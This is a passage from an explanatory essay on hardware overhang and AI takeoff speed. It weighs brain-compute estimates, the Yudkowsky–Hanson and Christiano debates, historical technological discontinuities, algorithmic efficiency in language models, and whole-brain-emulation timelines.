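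Joe Carlsmith (2020) compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* When he counted signals, he used a much lower average firing rate for neurons than Bostrom had, between once every ten seconds and once a second. With 10^14 to 10^15 connections and one to a hundred FLOP for each signal, this gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith also derived a ceiling from physics. A brain runs on about twenty watts, and erasing one bit at body temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. He concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10%.

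Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that reached customers around the beginning of 2025, has a rated speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the sixteen-bit precision common in AI work.

| Estimate of one brain | FLOP per second | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 1/22 of one |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | just under half of one |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10^17 | 44 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 440,000 |

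As *Transformative AI and Compute* warns about such measures, these are peak figures, and real programs get less out of a chip. Large training runs often reach a third to a half of the rated speed. Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 connections would fill the memory of about 500 B200s, although nobody knows whether a mind needs to store anything like that much.

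So the first premise has come true well ahead of 2040 if Moravec's figure or Carlsmith's middle one is right. In 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer, which cost about $100 million, first sustained 10^15 FLOP per second. A project that spent the same sum today, half on B200s at $35,000 each and half on buildings, power and networks, would have about 1,400 chips, enough for some 3,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because Roadrunner calculated with greater precision than AI needs. If a brain needs only 10^15 FLOP per second, the software is already eighteen years late and the overhang is large. At Bostrom's upper figure, however, the same $100 million buys about 32 brains, and at 10^21 FLOP per second it buys about a three-hundredth of one. Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does matters more than any plausible uncertainty about the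 doubling time.

### The critics of the second premise

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, disputed the step from hardware to software in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000). He wrote that programmers cannot make large programs reliable, and that under a kind of reverse Moore's law, software grows slower and more bloated as machines get faster, until it has used up the improvement. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, published on the website Edge, that programmers could learn from the brain. Researchers had already modelled more than a dozen regions that deal with hearing, and he expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, by about 2031.

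*IEEE Spectrum* collected further doubts in *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity* (2008). Hofstadter thought that life and intelligence were far more complex than believers in the singularity supposed, and doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. But in 2023 he told an interviewer that recent AI systems had shaken his core beliefs. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to expect a singularity, since processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Chalmers doubts only the timetable. He agrees that having fast computers isn't enough to know which algorithms to run, but still considers human-level AI likely within centuries.

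None of this conflicts with Shulman and Sandberg's conditional claim. Suppose an optimist expects the software in 2030 and a doubter expects it in 2060, but they agree on how much computation a brain requires and that hardware per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years. For the same money, the doubter should expect 4,096 times as many minds on the first day as the optimist. If Lanier and Chalmers are right that software is the hard part, that is a reason to expect the jump to come later and be sharper.

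Pinker can reject this argument by claiming that the software will never be written, since without it there is no jump, however many computers there are. A more moderate skeptic can argue that each decade without success makes eventual success less likely. The jump then becomes larger but less probable, and whether the danger rises or falls depends on which changes faster. But the difficulty of writing the software does not alone show that nobody will ever do it, given that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

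### Can a singularity be late and smooth?

Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. He reasoned that something must have delayed a late singularity, and if cheap hardware is available by 2040, the delay must have come from software. This holds only if hardware is in fact cheap enough by then. If a mind takes 10^21 FLOP per second, fitting that much into a single chip would take almost nineteen doublings, or about 47 years at two and a half years each. Hardware might then delay the singularity until the 2070s, and it might be quite gradual. This position is coherent, though Carlsmith's estimate makes it unlikely.

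Hardware might also stop improving. *Limits of Superintelligence* (2016), a post on a personal blog, argued that the end of Moore's law had more or less fixed machine intelligence per joule, so AI could grow only as fast as industry supplied chips and electricity. This was wrong about the following decade. Nvidia's B200 does about thirty times as many sixteen-bit operations per joule as the company's leading AI chip of 2016. But progress could still stop. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad points out that past hardware improvements took steadily increasing design effort, and that effort can't increase for ever.

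If hardware stopped improving, the overhang would stop growing but would not disappear. Suppose hardware per dollar reached the level of one mind, doubled every eighteen months for five more years and then stopped. The same money would then buy enough hardware for about ten minds, whether the software came the year after or a century later. Later software therefore makes the jump sharper only while hardware is still improving. Over Hofstadter's couple of centuries, doubling every two and a half years would multiply hardware by about 10^24, but growth would run into physical limits long before then.

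A wasteful first program would also make the singularity smoother. Suppose the available hardware is a thousand times what a well-written mind would need, but the first working program is a thousand times less efficient than it could be. N would then be 1. The number of minds would grow as programmers removed the waste, which would take around ten years if they matched the pace of planning algorithms between 1988 and 2003, which improved by a factor of two about once a year. Lanier meant his complaint about bloated software as bad news for AI, but here the bloat would make the transition gentler. However, *Computing overhang* points out that evolution did not design the brain's algorithms for AI, and that much more efficient ones may well exist. An efficient first program would make h smaller than any estimate based on the brain, and the jump larger.

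Waste is also more likely when hardware is abundant, which is a problem for the argument as a whole. Shulman and Sandberg treat the date of the software as independent of the hardware. But *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, reports Bostrom's view that more hardware reduces the understanding people need to build machine intelligence and makes brute-force methods more likely. A growing surplus would then tend to bring the software forward, in a form that uses much of the surplus. Something like this has happened with language models, whose developers use whatever computing power they can get. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) write that human-level AI has become a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. If they succeed, the software will arrive before 2040, the date Sandberg gave for the hardware alone.

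Finally, the software might come in pieces that are each worth running, in which case a large stock of hardware would not go from running no minds to running thousands in a single day.

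## Whether the software arrives all at once

The number of copies can go from none to a million in a day only if the program was worthless the day before. The overhang argument therefore holds only if the software for a mind is like a car, which doesn't move at all when just its ignition coil is missing, rather than like a hospital, which treats slightly fewer patients when it is one doctor short.

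### The case for one missing piece

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this question in a long series of posts on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky gave great weight to insights, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Someone who learns algebra, for example, no longer needs a separate trick for each type of word problem. He thought AI researchers lacked some of these insights and that adding more hand-written rules would not make up for the lack. One of his illustrations was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer was much like the one below it, but with the fifty-seventh, each fission could cause slightly more than one further fission, so the pile could sustain a chain reaction.

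Yudkowsky's main evidence is biological. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and much the same layout, but humans have developed technologies, such as spacecraft, that chimpanzees can't develop even in part. He infers that a modest change in brain design during human evolution made an enormous difference to what the mind could do. Natural selection had only a few million years to make the change, so it can't have been very complicated. AI researchers who improve their systems steadily might cross the same threshold without knowing where it is.

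Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to overhangs in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that the change from ape to human was gradual, but say other animals still had no time to adapt. Even if the smartest AI always occupies much of the world's hardware, they doubt that change must be gradual, because such an AI might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter ones to run. They see a lot of room for improvement, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. In this reply, though, the jump comes from what the AI discovers rather than from hardware that piled up while people were missing an idea.

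A threshold can also arise without any missing piece. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right with probability p finishes the job with probability p^100. At 95% per step it succeeds 0.6% of the time, so nobody would use it. If its error rate halves every year, its success rate rises to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over the next four years. The owners of idle computers would go from having no use for the program to wanting many copies, even though it improved at a steady rate. But this takes years, and jobs with fewer steps would become worth automating earlier.

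### The case for many small pieces

Hanson replied that most progress, in AI as elsewhere, comes from many small improvements that spread from one group to another. He thought people overrated a mind's basic design and underrated its contents. In 2008, he defended Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense knowledge into a database since 1984. He argued that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If he is right, a program with half the knowledge is still quite useful, and its owners will run it.

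Nine years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a simple, general method had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that a system able to do most of what people do would need a vast number of such tools.

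The evidence from language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The models' design is short and general, as Yudkowsky would expect, and nobody had to enter the facts by hand. But they become useful by absorbing a huge amount of content, they have improved gradually, and several companies have remained close competitors, all of which fits Hanson's view better.

Hanson expected the first artificial minds to be scanned human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, therefore says Christiano now holds "the gradualist torch". In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, somebody will build one that does it slightly worse. This matters for the overhang because people with plenty of cheap hardware can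 make up for poor software by using more of it. If a program needs a thousand computers to do one clerk's work, a company will still run it if the computers cost less than the clerk. The surplus hardware will then already be running the inferior version when the better one arrives, so the better one will have to displace a program that already works.

Christiano also responds to the argument from chimpanzees. He argues that natural selection did not favour their ancestors for doing science or building technology, so chimpanzees' lack of talent for these things shows little about how hard such talent is to acquire. Once selection began to reward culture and tools, it could easily improve traits it had neglected. AI developers, however, have tried to make their systems useful from the beginning, so they should have made the easy improvements along the way.

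I would call this the stronger side of the exchange, except that searching hard for an idea doesn't guarantee finding it.

 

People carried heavy suitcases through stations for generations before wheeled ones became common, even though wheels already existed. Such delays seem to be rare when a great deal of money is at stake, as it is in AI.

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two claims that people often run together: that human-level AI will emerge suddenly, and that explosive change will follow. In an interview that year with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he discussed the first as the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a complete mind appears in a world where little else is more capable than narrow programs. The overhang argument is about the second claim but depends on the first.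 Defenders can answer that gradual emergence might still be very quick, a distinction that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also draws.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Christiano's expectation that a slightly worse version will come first would be a weak guide if sudden jumps were common in other technologies. AI Impacts spent several years looking for such jumps, using a method it published as *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019). The researchers collected records such as the tallest building or the fastest Atlantic crossing, extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new record came.

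*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and another five clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. A further 48 produced jumps of at least ten years in trends too irregular to be sure. At least one of the large, clear jumps appeared in 32% of the trends. That is an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers picked many trends on the suspicion that they contained a jump. The average rate was about one large jump per trend per thousand years. At that rate, a trend has roughly a 3% chance of one in the next thirty years.

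Many of the jumps were in features that few people were competing to improve. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, some 400 years ahead of the trend, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Trends in such product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This supports the gradualists, since companies compete fiercely over how capable their AI systems are.

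Nuclear weapons are a hard case for the view that technology improves gradually. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, which Grace (2015) puts at some 6,000 years of progress in one step. Even so, Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A participant in the discussion *observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the achievement, so physics alone does not explain the suddenness. Grace notes that software avoids this kind of production delay because nobody has to build a factory to deploy a new algorithm.

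Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and two of these work much like an overhang. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the best ocean liners would average in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes became faster every year but did not affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when one had the range to cross without stopping and averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Their speed had built up before they had the range to use it on this route, as hardware might build up before there is software to use it. In 1957, the first intercontinental missile produced a similar jump in the speed record for carrying military payloads across the Atlantic.

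Grace points out that anyone who followed the separate trend for rockets could have seen that second jump coming. Aeroplanes had also been carrying people, mail and bombs for years before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop, so the jump in the record did not reflect a jump in aviation itself.

(The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, caused a bigger jump still. AI Impacts puts it at 2,085 years for a short message, but the cable was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.)

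In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts concludes that the default chance of a large jump is low, and calls the arguments that human-level AI is an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". But a participant in *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* looked at 50 technologies and found a rate of big jumps well above the 5% that others in the discussion had assumed. The rate depends a good deal on which trends one picks and what counts as big. Grace found that 15 of 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

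### What happened in chess

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace studied how algorithms improved in fields including chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. Her main result, as reported in Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), was that better algorithms contributed about 50 to 100% as much to performance as better hardware did. The algorithmic improvements were mostly small, and over several years they formed a fairly smooth curve.

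Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can run a new program at the speed of an old computer. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 chips built for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, a contributor to LessWrong, asked when an ordinary computer could have done the same with today's software. He matched Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs, against itself with half the thinking time, which is equivalent to running it on a computer half as fast. By repeating this, he estimated its strength on slower and slower machines. He concluded that a 1994 desktop computer running Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level.

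A year later Hippke redid the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measurements of Stockfish's speed on actual old computers, and moved the date to 1997. Ordinary programs on ordinary computers reached that level only in about 2006. So for most of a decade, people had desktop computers that could have matched the world champion if somebody had written the program. The dates are rough, since the speeds of the older machines could be off by a factor of a few. The advantage of newer software also shrinks on very old computers. Halving the computation lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points near the top of Hippke's range and by 335 points at the bottom, so even the best program plays badly on a slow enough machine.

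This was an overhang by the looser definition, but no sudden break followed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes regular progress, with one notable jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to better than any person, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. The programs of the 1990s were already worth running, and each new one used the same machines a little better, so the surplus shrank over years. Chess is a narrow skill, though, so its history might not reveal a threshold in general intelligence.

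### Language models and the hardware they need

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano raised a question that also matters for language models. Developers have made these models more capable largely by training them with more computation, and the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. The best model at any time has needed roughly all the hardware its makers could get for training. This is close to the hardware-limited case in which Shulman and Sandberg expected a gradual change, leaving aside the machines that become free when training ends.

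Training methods have also improved. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation is ten times as efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible for that progress. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the gains overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total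 was less than a factor of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from the older LSTM, which reads a text word by word and carries a running memory. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, and was about eightfold at one level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 level on the general trend for notable models (the very largest models used far more), they credit the switch with a factor of 352. Dividing the computation better between model size and amount of text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

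The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about a fifth of nine years' gains to the transformer, compared with nearly three-quarters here.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, their result supports both sides. An invention that helps only at great scale is of little use to a small group with a few computers, and may not even look promising at that scale, so the software can't get far ahead of the hardware. But progress that comes mostly from one invention is less steady than Hanson supposed, and the later such an invention comes, the larger the immediate gain. They estimate that switching to transformers brought a gain of about 77-fold at the typical budgets of 2017 and several hundred-fold at those of 2023. If nobody had thought of transformers until 2023, the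 larger gain would have been available at once.

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary. Gundlach and colleagues get a factor of 2.1 and cite 2.8 from Ho and colleagues. The gap is slightly smaller than those figures suggest, because a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5 a year. An earlier study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a 44-fold gain from 2012 to 2019, or 1.7 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the current figure was about four.

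At these rates, a breakthrough would have to be very large to stand out. A method a thousand times as efficient as today's would equal about nine years of progress if efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, or five years if it grows fourfold, so AI Impacts would not count it even as a ten-year jump.

### A method far cheaper than today's

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in a pair of 2025 essays that language models will never become AI that can, for instance, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex. The cortex consists of many similar units, a rather small genome holds the plan for the whole brain, and that one plan was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that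 intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

He guesses that such an AI could run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. If the computation used for training has kept growing fourfold a year, that is less than a 250,000th of the amount used in 2026, a jump equal to nine to seventeen years of progress at the rates above. He expects that getting from the first version that seems at all relevant to one far beyond human ability would take very little work, perhaps zero to thirty person-years, and that the whole transition would take two years at most. The AI would not have to improve itself, because the hardware would already be there.

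Byrnes also replies to Christiano that the slightly worse version will exist, but nobody will care about it because language models will already do everything it can do. Aeroplanes were in a similar position in 1910, when they existed but people still needed ships to cross the Atlantic.

An older forum post, *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, made a similar prediction. Its author thought that AI lacked one or more major theoretical insights about how mammalian brains work, and that an algorithm based on them would more likely than not run well enough on ordinary chips for a start-up to build a superintelligence. A reader replied that existing algorithms might also get there with more hardware, in which case the surplus hardware would already be in use when the insights came.

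There are other reasons for doubt. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for over a century without finding a simple core, and several rival designs have caught up with the transformer without clearly beating it. It is also doubtful that one graphics card would be enough, since at one byte per connection a brain would fill the memory of about 4,000 RTX 4090s. And if language models don't stall, they may find the new algorithm themselves, when they already occupy most of the hardware. Byrnes himself thinks that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead continuously to superintelligence.

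### What a smooth index can show

Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, sped up in 2024 but shows no sudden jump. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, its o1 model 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about 166 for September 2026, so GPT-6 Astra was roughly a month early.

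This is good evidence that progress in language models has not so far depended on finding one missing piece that suddenly made the rest work. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because a one-point gain on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in the work a system can do. In the example of the 100-step job, a steady halving of the error rate took the system from almost worthless to fairly reliable in four years. A similar change in usefulness could happen while the index rises in a straight line.

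The index also covers only systems that somebody has built and tested. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when the first aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping. Nobody could have predicted that flight from the liners' steady improvement, and people who wanted a warning had to watch the range of aeroplanes. If Byrnes is right, the corresponding signs in AI would be small experiments by researchers whose programs still do worse than a language model at everything.

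## Brain emulation and the technology that is finished last

Byrnes's breakthrough would require somebody to discover the core of human intelligence. Brain emulation would avoid that step, because engineers would copy a brain that already works. The phrase "software that runs millions of fast minds" describes emulation literally, because each copy would be a program reproducing a particular person's brain. Whether the first emulations would be few or very many depends largely on which of three technologies engineers finish last.

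### Scanning, modelling and computing

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, sets out three requirements for emulating a brain. The first is scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show every connection between neurons. The second is modelling, or working out from the images what each cell and connection does with the signals it receives and how it changes with experience. The third is a computer big and fast enough to run the resulting model.

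Emulating a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, but not how they produce intelligence together. Similarly, someone can copy out a book in a foreign language by recognizing the letters, without following the plot.

The copy does have to reproduce the brain's inner workings, though, and not just its owner's behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or not.

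*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) counts a simulated body and environment as a fourth requirement. An emulation would need both, but they are unlikely to delay it. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for simulating a body and convincing surroundings come to less than 10^15 FLOP per second, under a thousandth of their lowest plausible figure for the brain.

### How the level of detail changes the number of copies

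Nobody knows how finely a model has to represent the brain. The roadmap ranks the possibilities from level 1, with a few hundred large modules, to level 11, with quantum interactions between molecules. Most of the workshop's participants expected the answer to lie between levels 4 and 6. A level 4 model treats each neuron as a unit that fires or doesn't. A level 5 model divides neurons into small compartments and follows the voltages and currents in each. Level 6 adds chemical concentrations.

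The computing power required rises steeply. For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 compartments, 10,000 time steps a second and 1,000 FLOP per compartment per step, for a total of 10^22 FLOP per second.

The world's AI hardware at the end of 2025 illustrates the effect on the number of copies. A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts that hardware at the equivalent of 18 million H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each H100 does about 67 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the kind of arithmetic that brain models use, so together they do about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

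| Level of detail | FLOP per second for one brain | Copies on all AI hardware of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, firing neurons | 10^18 | about 1,200 |
| 5, electrical detail | 10^22 | about an eighth of one |
| 6, chemical detail | 10^25 | about an 8,000th of one |

Moving from level 4 to level 5 divides the number of copies by 10,000. All these figures are far above Carlsmith's 10^15, because he estimated what it would take to match what the brain accomplishes by any method, while an emulation has to reproduce how the brain does it.

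The roadmap also estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing. For level 4, the estimate was 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. In 2026, $1 million buys 28 of Nvidia's B200 chips, about a sixteenth of the computing that level 4 requires, even at low precision. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, $1 million will buy enough for level 4 in about 2036 and for level 5 in about 2069.

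### What follows from the order

If computing comes last and level 5 is necessary, then on the same trend a project with $1 billion could afford its first emulation around 2044. That would buy one mind working at human speed or slower. The price would take another ten doublings, or twenty-five years, to fall to $1 million. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses (the connections between neurons) as a person, so the same money would have bought a mouse emulation twenty-five years earlier, giving people a long warning.

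If modelling comes last, there is an overhang when the first emulation works, and copies can multiply immediately. There may also be little warning. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, imagines a breakthrough in neuroscience after the public has concluded that the field is making no progress. If scanning comes last, copies multiply just as quickly, but they may all descend from the few people whose brains have been scanned.

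Even if computing is the last technology to be finished, the number of emulations could still jump suddenly. The roadmap suggests that the first emulation might need more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know which details matter. A team could spend a billion dollars running one brain at level 5, discover a year later that level 4 works just as well, and then have enough computing power to run 10,000.

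Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They added, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would be larger. These recommendations can conflict. If scanning is ready decades before modelling, both scans and hardware will accumulate in the meantime. The first emulations might then be copies of many different people, which sounds better than copies of one person, but they would arrive all at once.

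The safety of brain emulation also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but much more likely to upset the balance of power between states if computing time is easy to steal.

Sandberg had considered emulation as a way to avoid a late and sharp AI singularity. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he suggested that faster work on scanning and neuroscience might bring an earlier emulation singularity, limited by hardware. But he saw that if the neuroscience stalled, the hardware overhang would build up again.

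### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg later tried to estimate how likely each order is. His program simulated 100,000 futures, randomly choosing for each one the level of detail required, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future course for computer prices, and the years in which scanning and neuroscience would succeed. In each future, emulation arrived once the last requirement was met.

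Half of the successful futures had emulation by 2064, and only 2.4% had it before 2040. Computing was the last technology to be finished in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg also estimated how many emulations $1 million would run when the technology first arrived, since an emulation starts to compete with a human worker at about that price. When computing came last, $1 million would run between a thousandth of an emulation and one whole emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, it would usually run fewer than a thousand, but the number reached billions in some futures, those in which brains turned out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came very late. He was unsure how seriously to take those futures.

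The results depend heavily on the computer prices used. An earlier version used different historical data and had neuroscience finishing last in 51% of cases and computing in 32%, with a median date of 2059. Hanson objected, in *Computing cost floor soon*, that it made the cost of computing fall to a permanent minimum within a few decades. Sandberg's revised paper also tries a plain exponential with no minimum. This moved the median later rather than earlier, to 2115, because the fitted curve missed the faster progress after 2000. Computing was generally last.

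The simulation shows that equally reasonable readings of the same history of computing can lead to either a gradual or a sudden arrival of brain emulation. It can't settle which technology will be last, because the dates for scanning and neuroscience are Sandberg's own guesses, and he says the predictions need "a great deal of salt".

### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society that might follow and calls emulations "ems". According to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, ems could be very powerful because they would be fast and easy to copy.

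In Hanson's scenario, a typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and the population soon reaches billions and perhaps trillions. Most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, because employers who can hire any number of copies of the best worker have no reason to hire the second best. Competition between copies pushes their wages down towards the cost of the hardware they run on. Hanson expects this economy to double every month or so.

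Present hardware could not run an emulation at Hanson's thousandfold speed. Detailed brain models advance in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step has to finish within 20 microseconds. By the 2026 forum post's estimate, the calculations for the neurons alone take 11 microseconds, so five times human speed is feasible but ten times is not. At a thousand times human speed, a step would last a tenth of a microsecond, about a tenth of the time a signal takes to travel between two computers in a data centre and back. Hanson's typical em would therefore need a machine built very differently, perhaps with memory and processing packed much closer together.

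The population would be small at first, too. The post estimates that one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s and cost around $40,000 an hour, and that all the AI hardware of 2025 could run about 900. (These are rough estimates made with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.) That is close to the 1,200 in the table, but here the limit is memory. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program that updates connections only when a signal arrives can skip nearly all the arithmetic. It still has to keep the state of every connection in memory, which is why it needs so many chips.

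### Where the three technologies stand

Scanning has made great progress since the roadmap, and researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500, for a tiny worm in the 1980s, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain mapped in comparable detail each measure about one cubic millimetre. In the human piece, researchers have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

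But more machines could do most of this work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that about 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. The technique swells the tissue so that ordinary light can show its finer parts, and the equipment would cost perhaps $4 billion. Software is also taking over the checking. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a Google program that proofreads 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, although at that rate a single copy would need about 15,000 hours for one cubic millimetre.

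In 2024, a research group simulated 86 billion very simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at about 1/120 of real-time speed. Memory is now a bigger obstacle than calculation speed. One modern chip can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain model, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip holds.

Modelling is much further behind. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of it. The best simulation crawls convincingly, but it can't learn because its connections never change. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they respond or how they change over days. Researchers would like to observe the same connections repeatedly to find that out, but the imaging methods that are detailed enough destroy the tissue. Nobody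 has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Wiring diagrams do help, since models of the fly's brain have correctly predicted some of the circuits for feeding and grooming, but these models are far from emulating a whole fly.

For now, modelling seems most likely to be finished last. Money can buy microscopes and chips much more readily than understanding. In the Asimov Press article, Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, guesses that a first human emulation might be possible by the late 2040s, though he would not be surprised by a delay of another 20 to 50 years. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warns that most such forecasts cover only some of the required technologies and can miss a slow one.

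Even if modelling is the last technology to be finished, the size of the jump depends on the emulations' level of detail. Suppose the models are ready in 2048 and computing has stayed on the trend above. At level 4, $1 million would buy hardware for about 28 emulations, enough for a sudden change in the labour market. At level 5, it would buy about 1/350 of the hardware for one emulation, and the arrival would be almost as gradual as if computing had been finished last. Better programming would bring the level 5 case closer to the level 4 case.

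### Would half an emulation use up the hardware?

Christiano's argument that somebody will build a slightly worse version first should apply here too. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a version of it. Research on emulation would produce partial results for years, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron or a good account of how one region learns. AI developers would build whatever was useful into their own systems. The essay warns that this would speed up dangerous AI, but it would also affect the overhang, because systems based on parts of the brain would already be running on the hardware by the time anyone had emulated a whole one.

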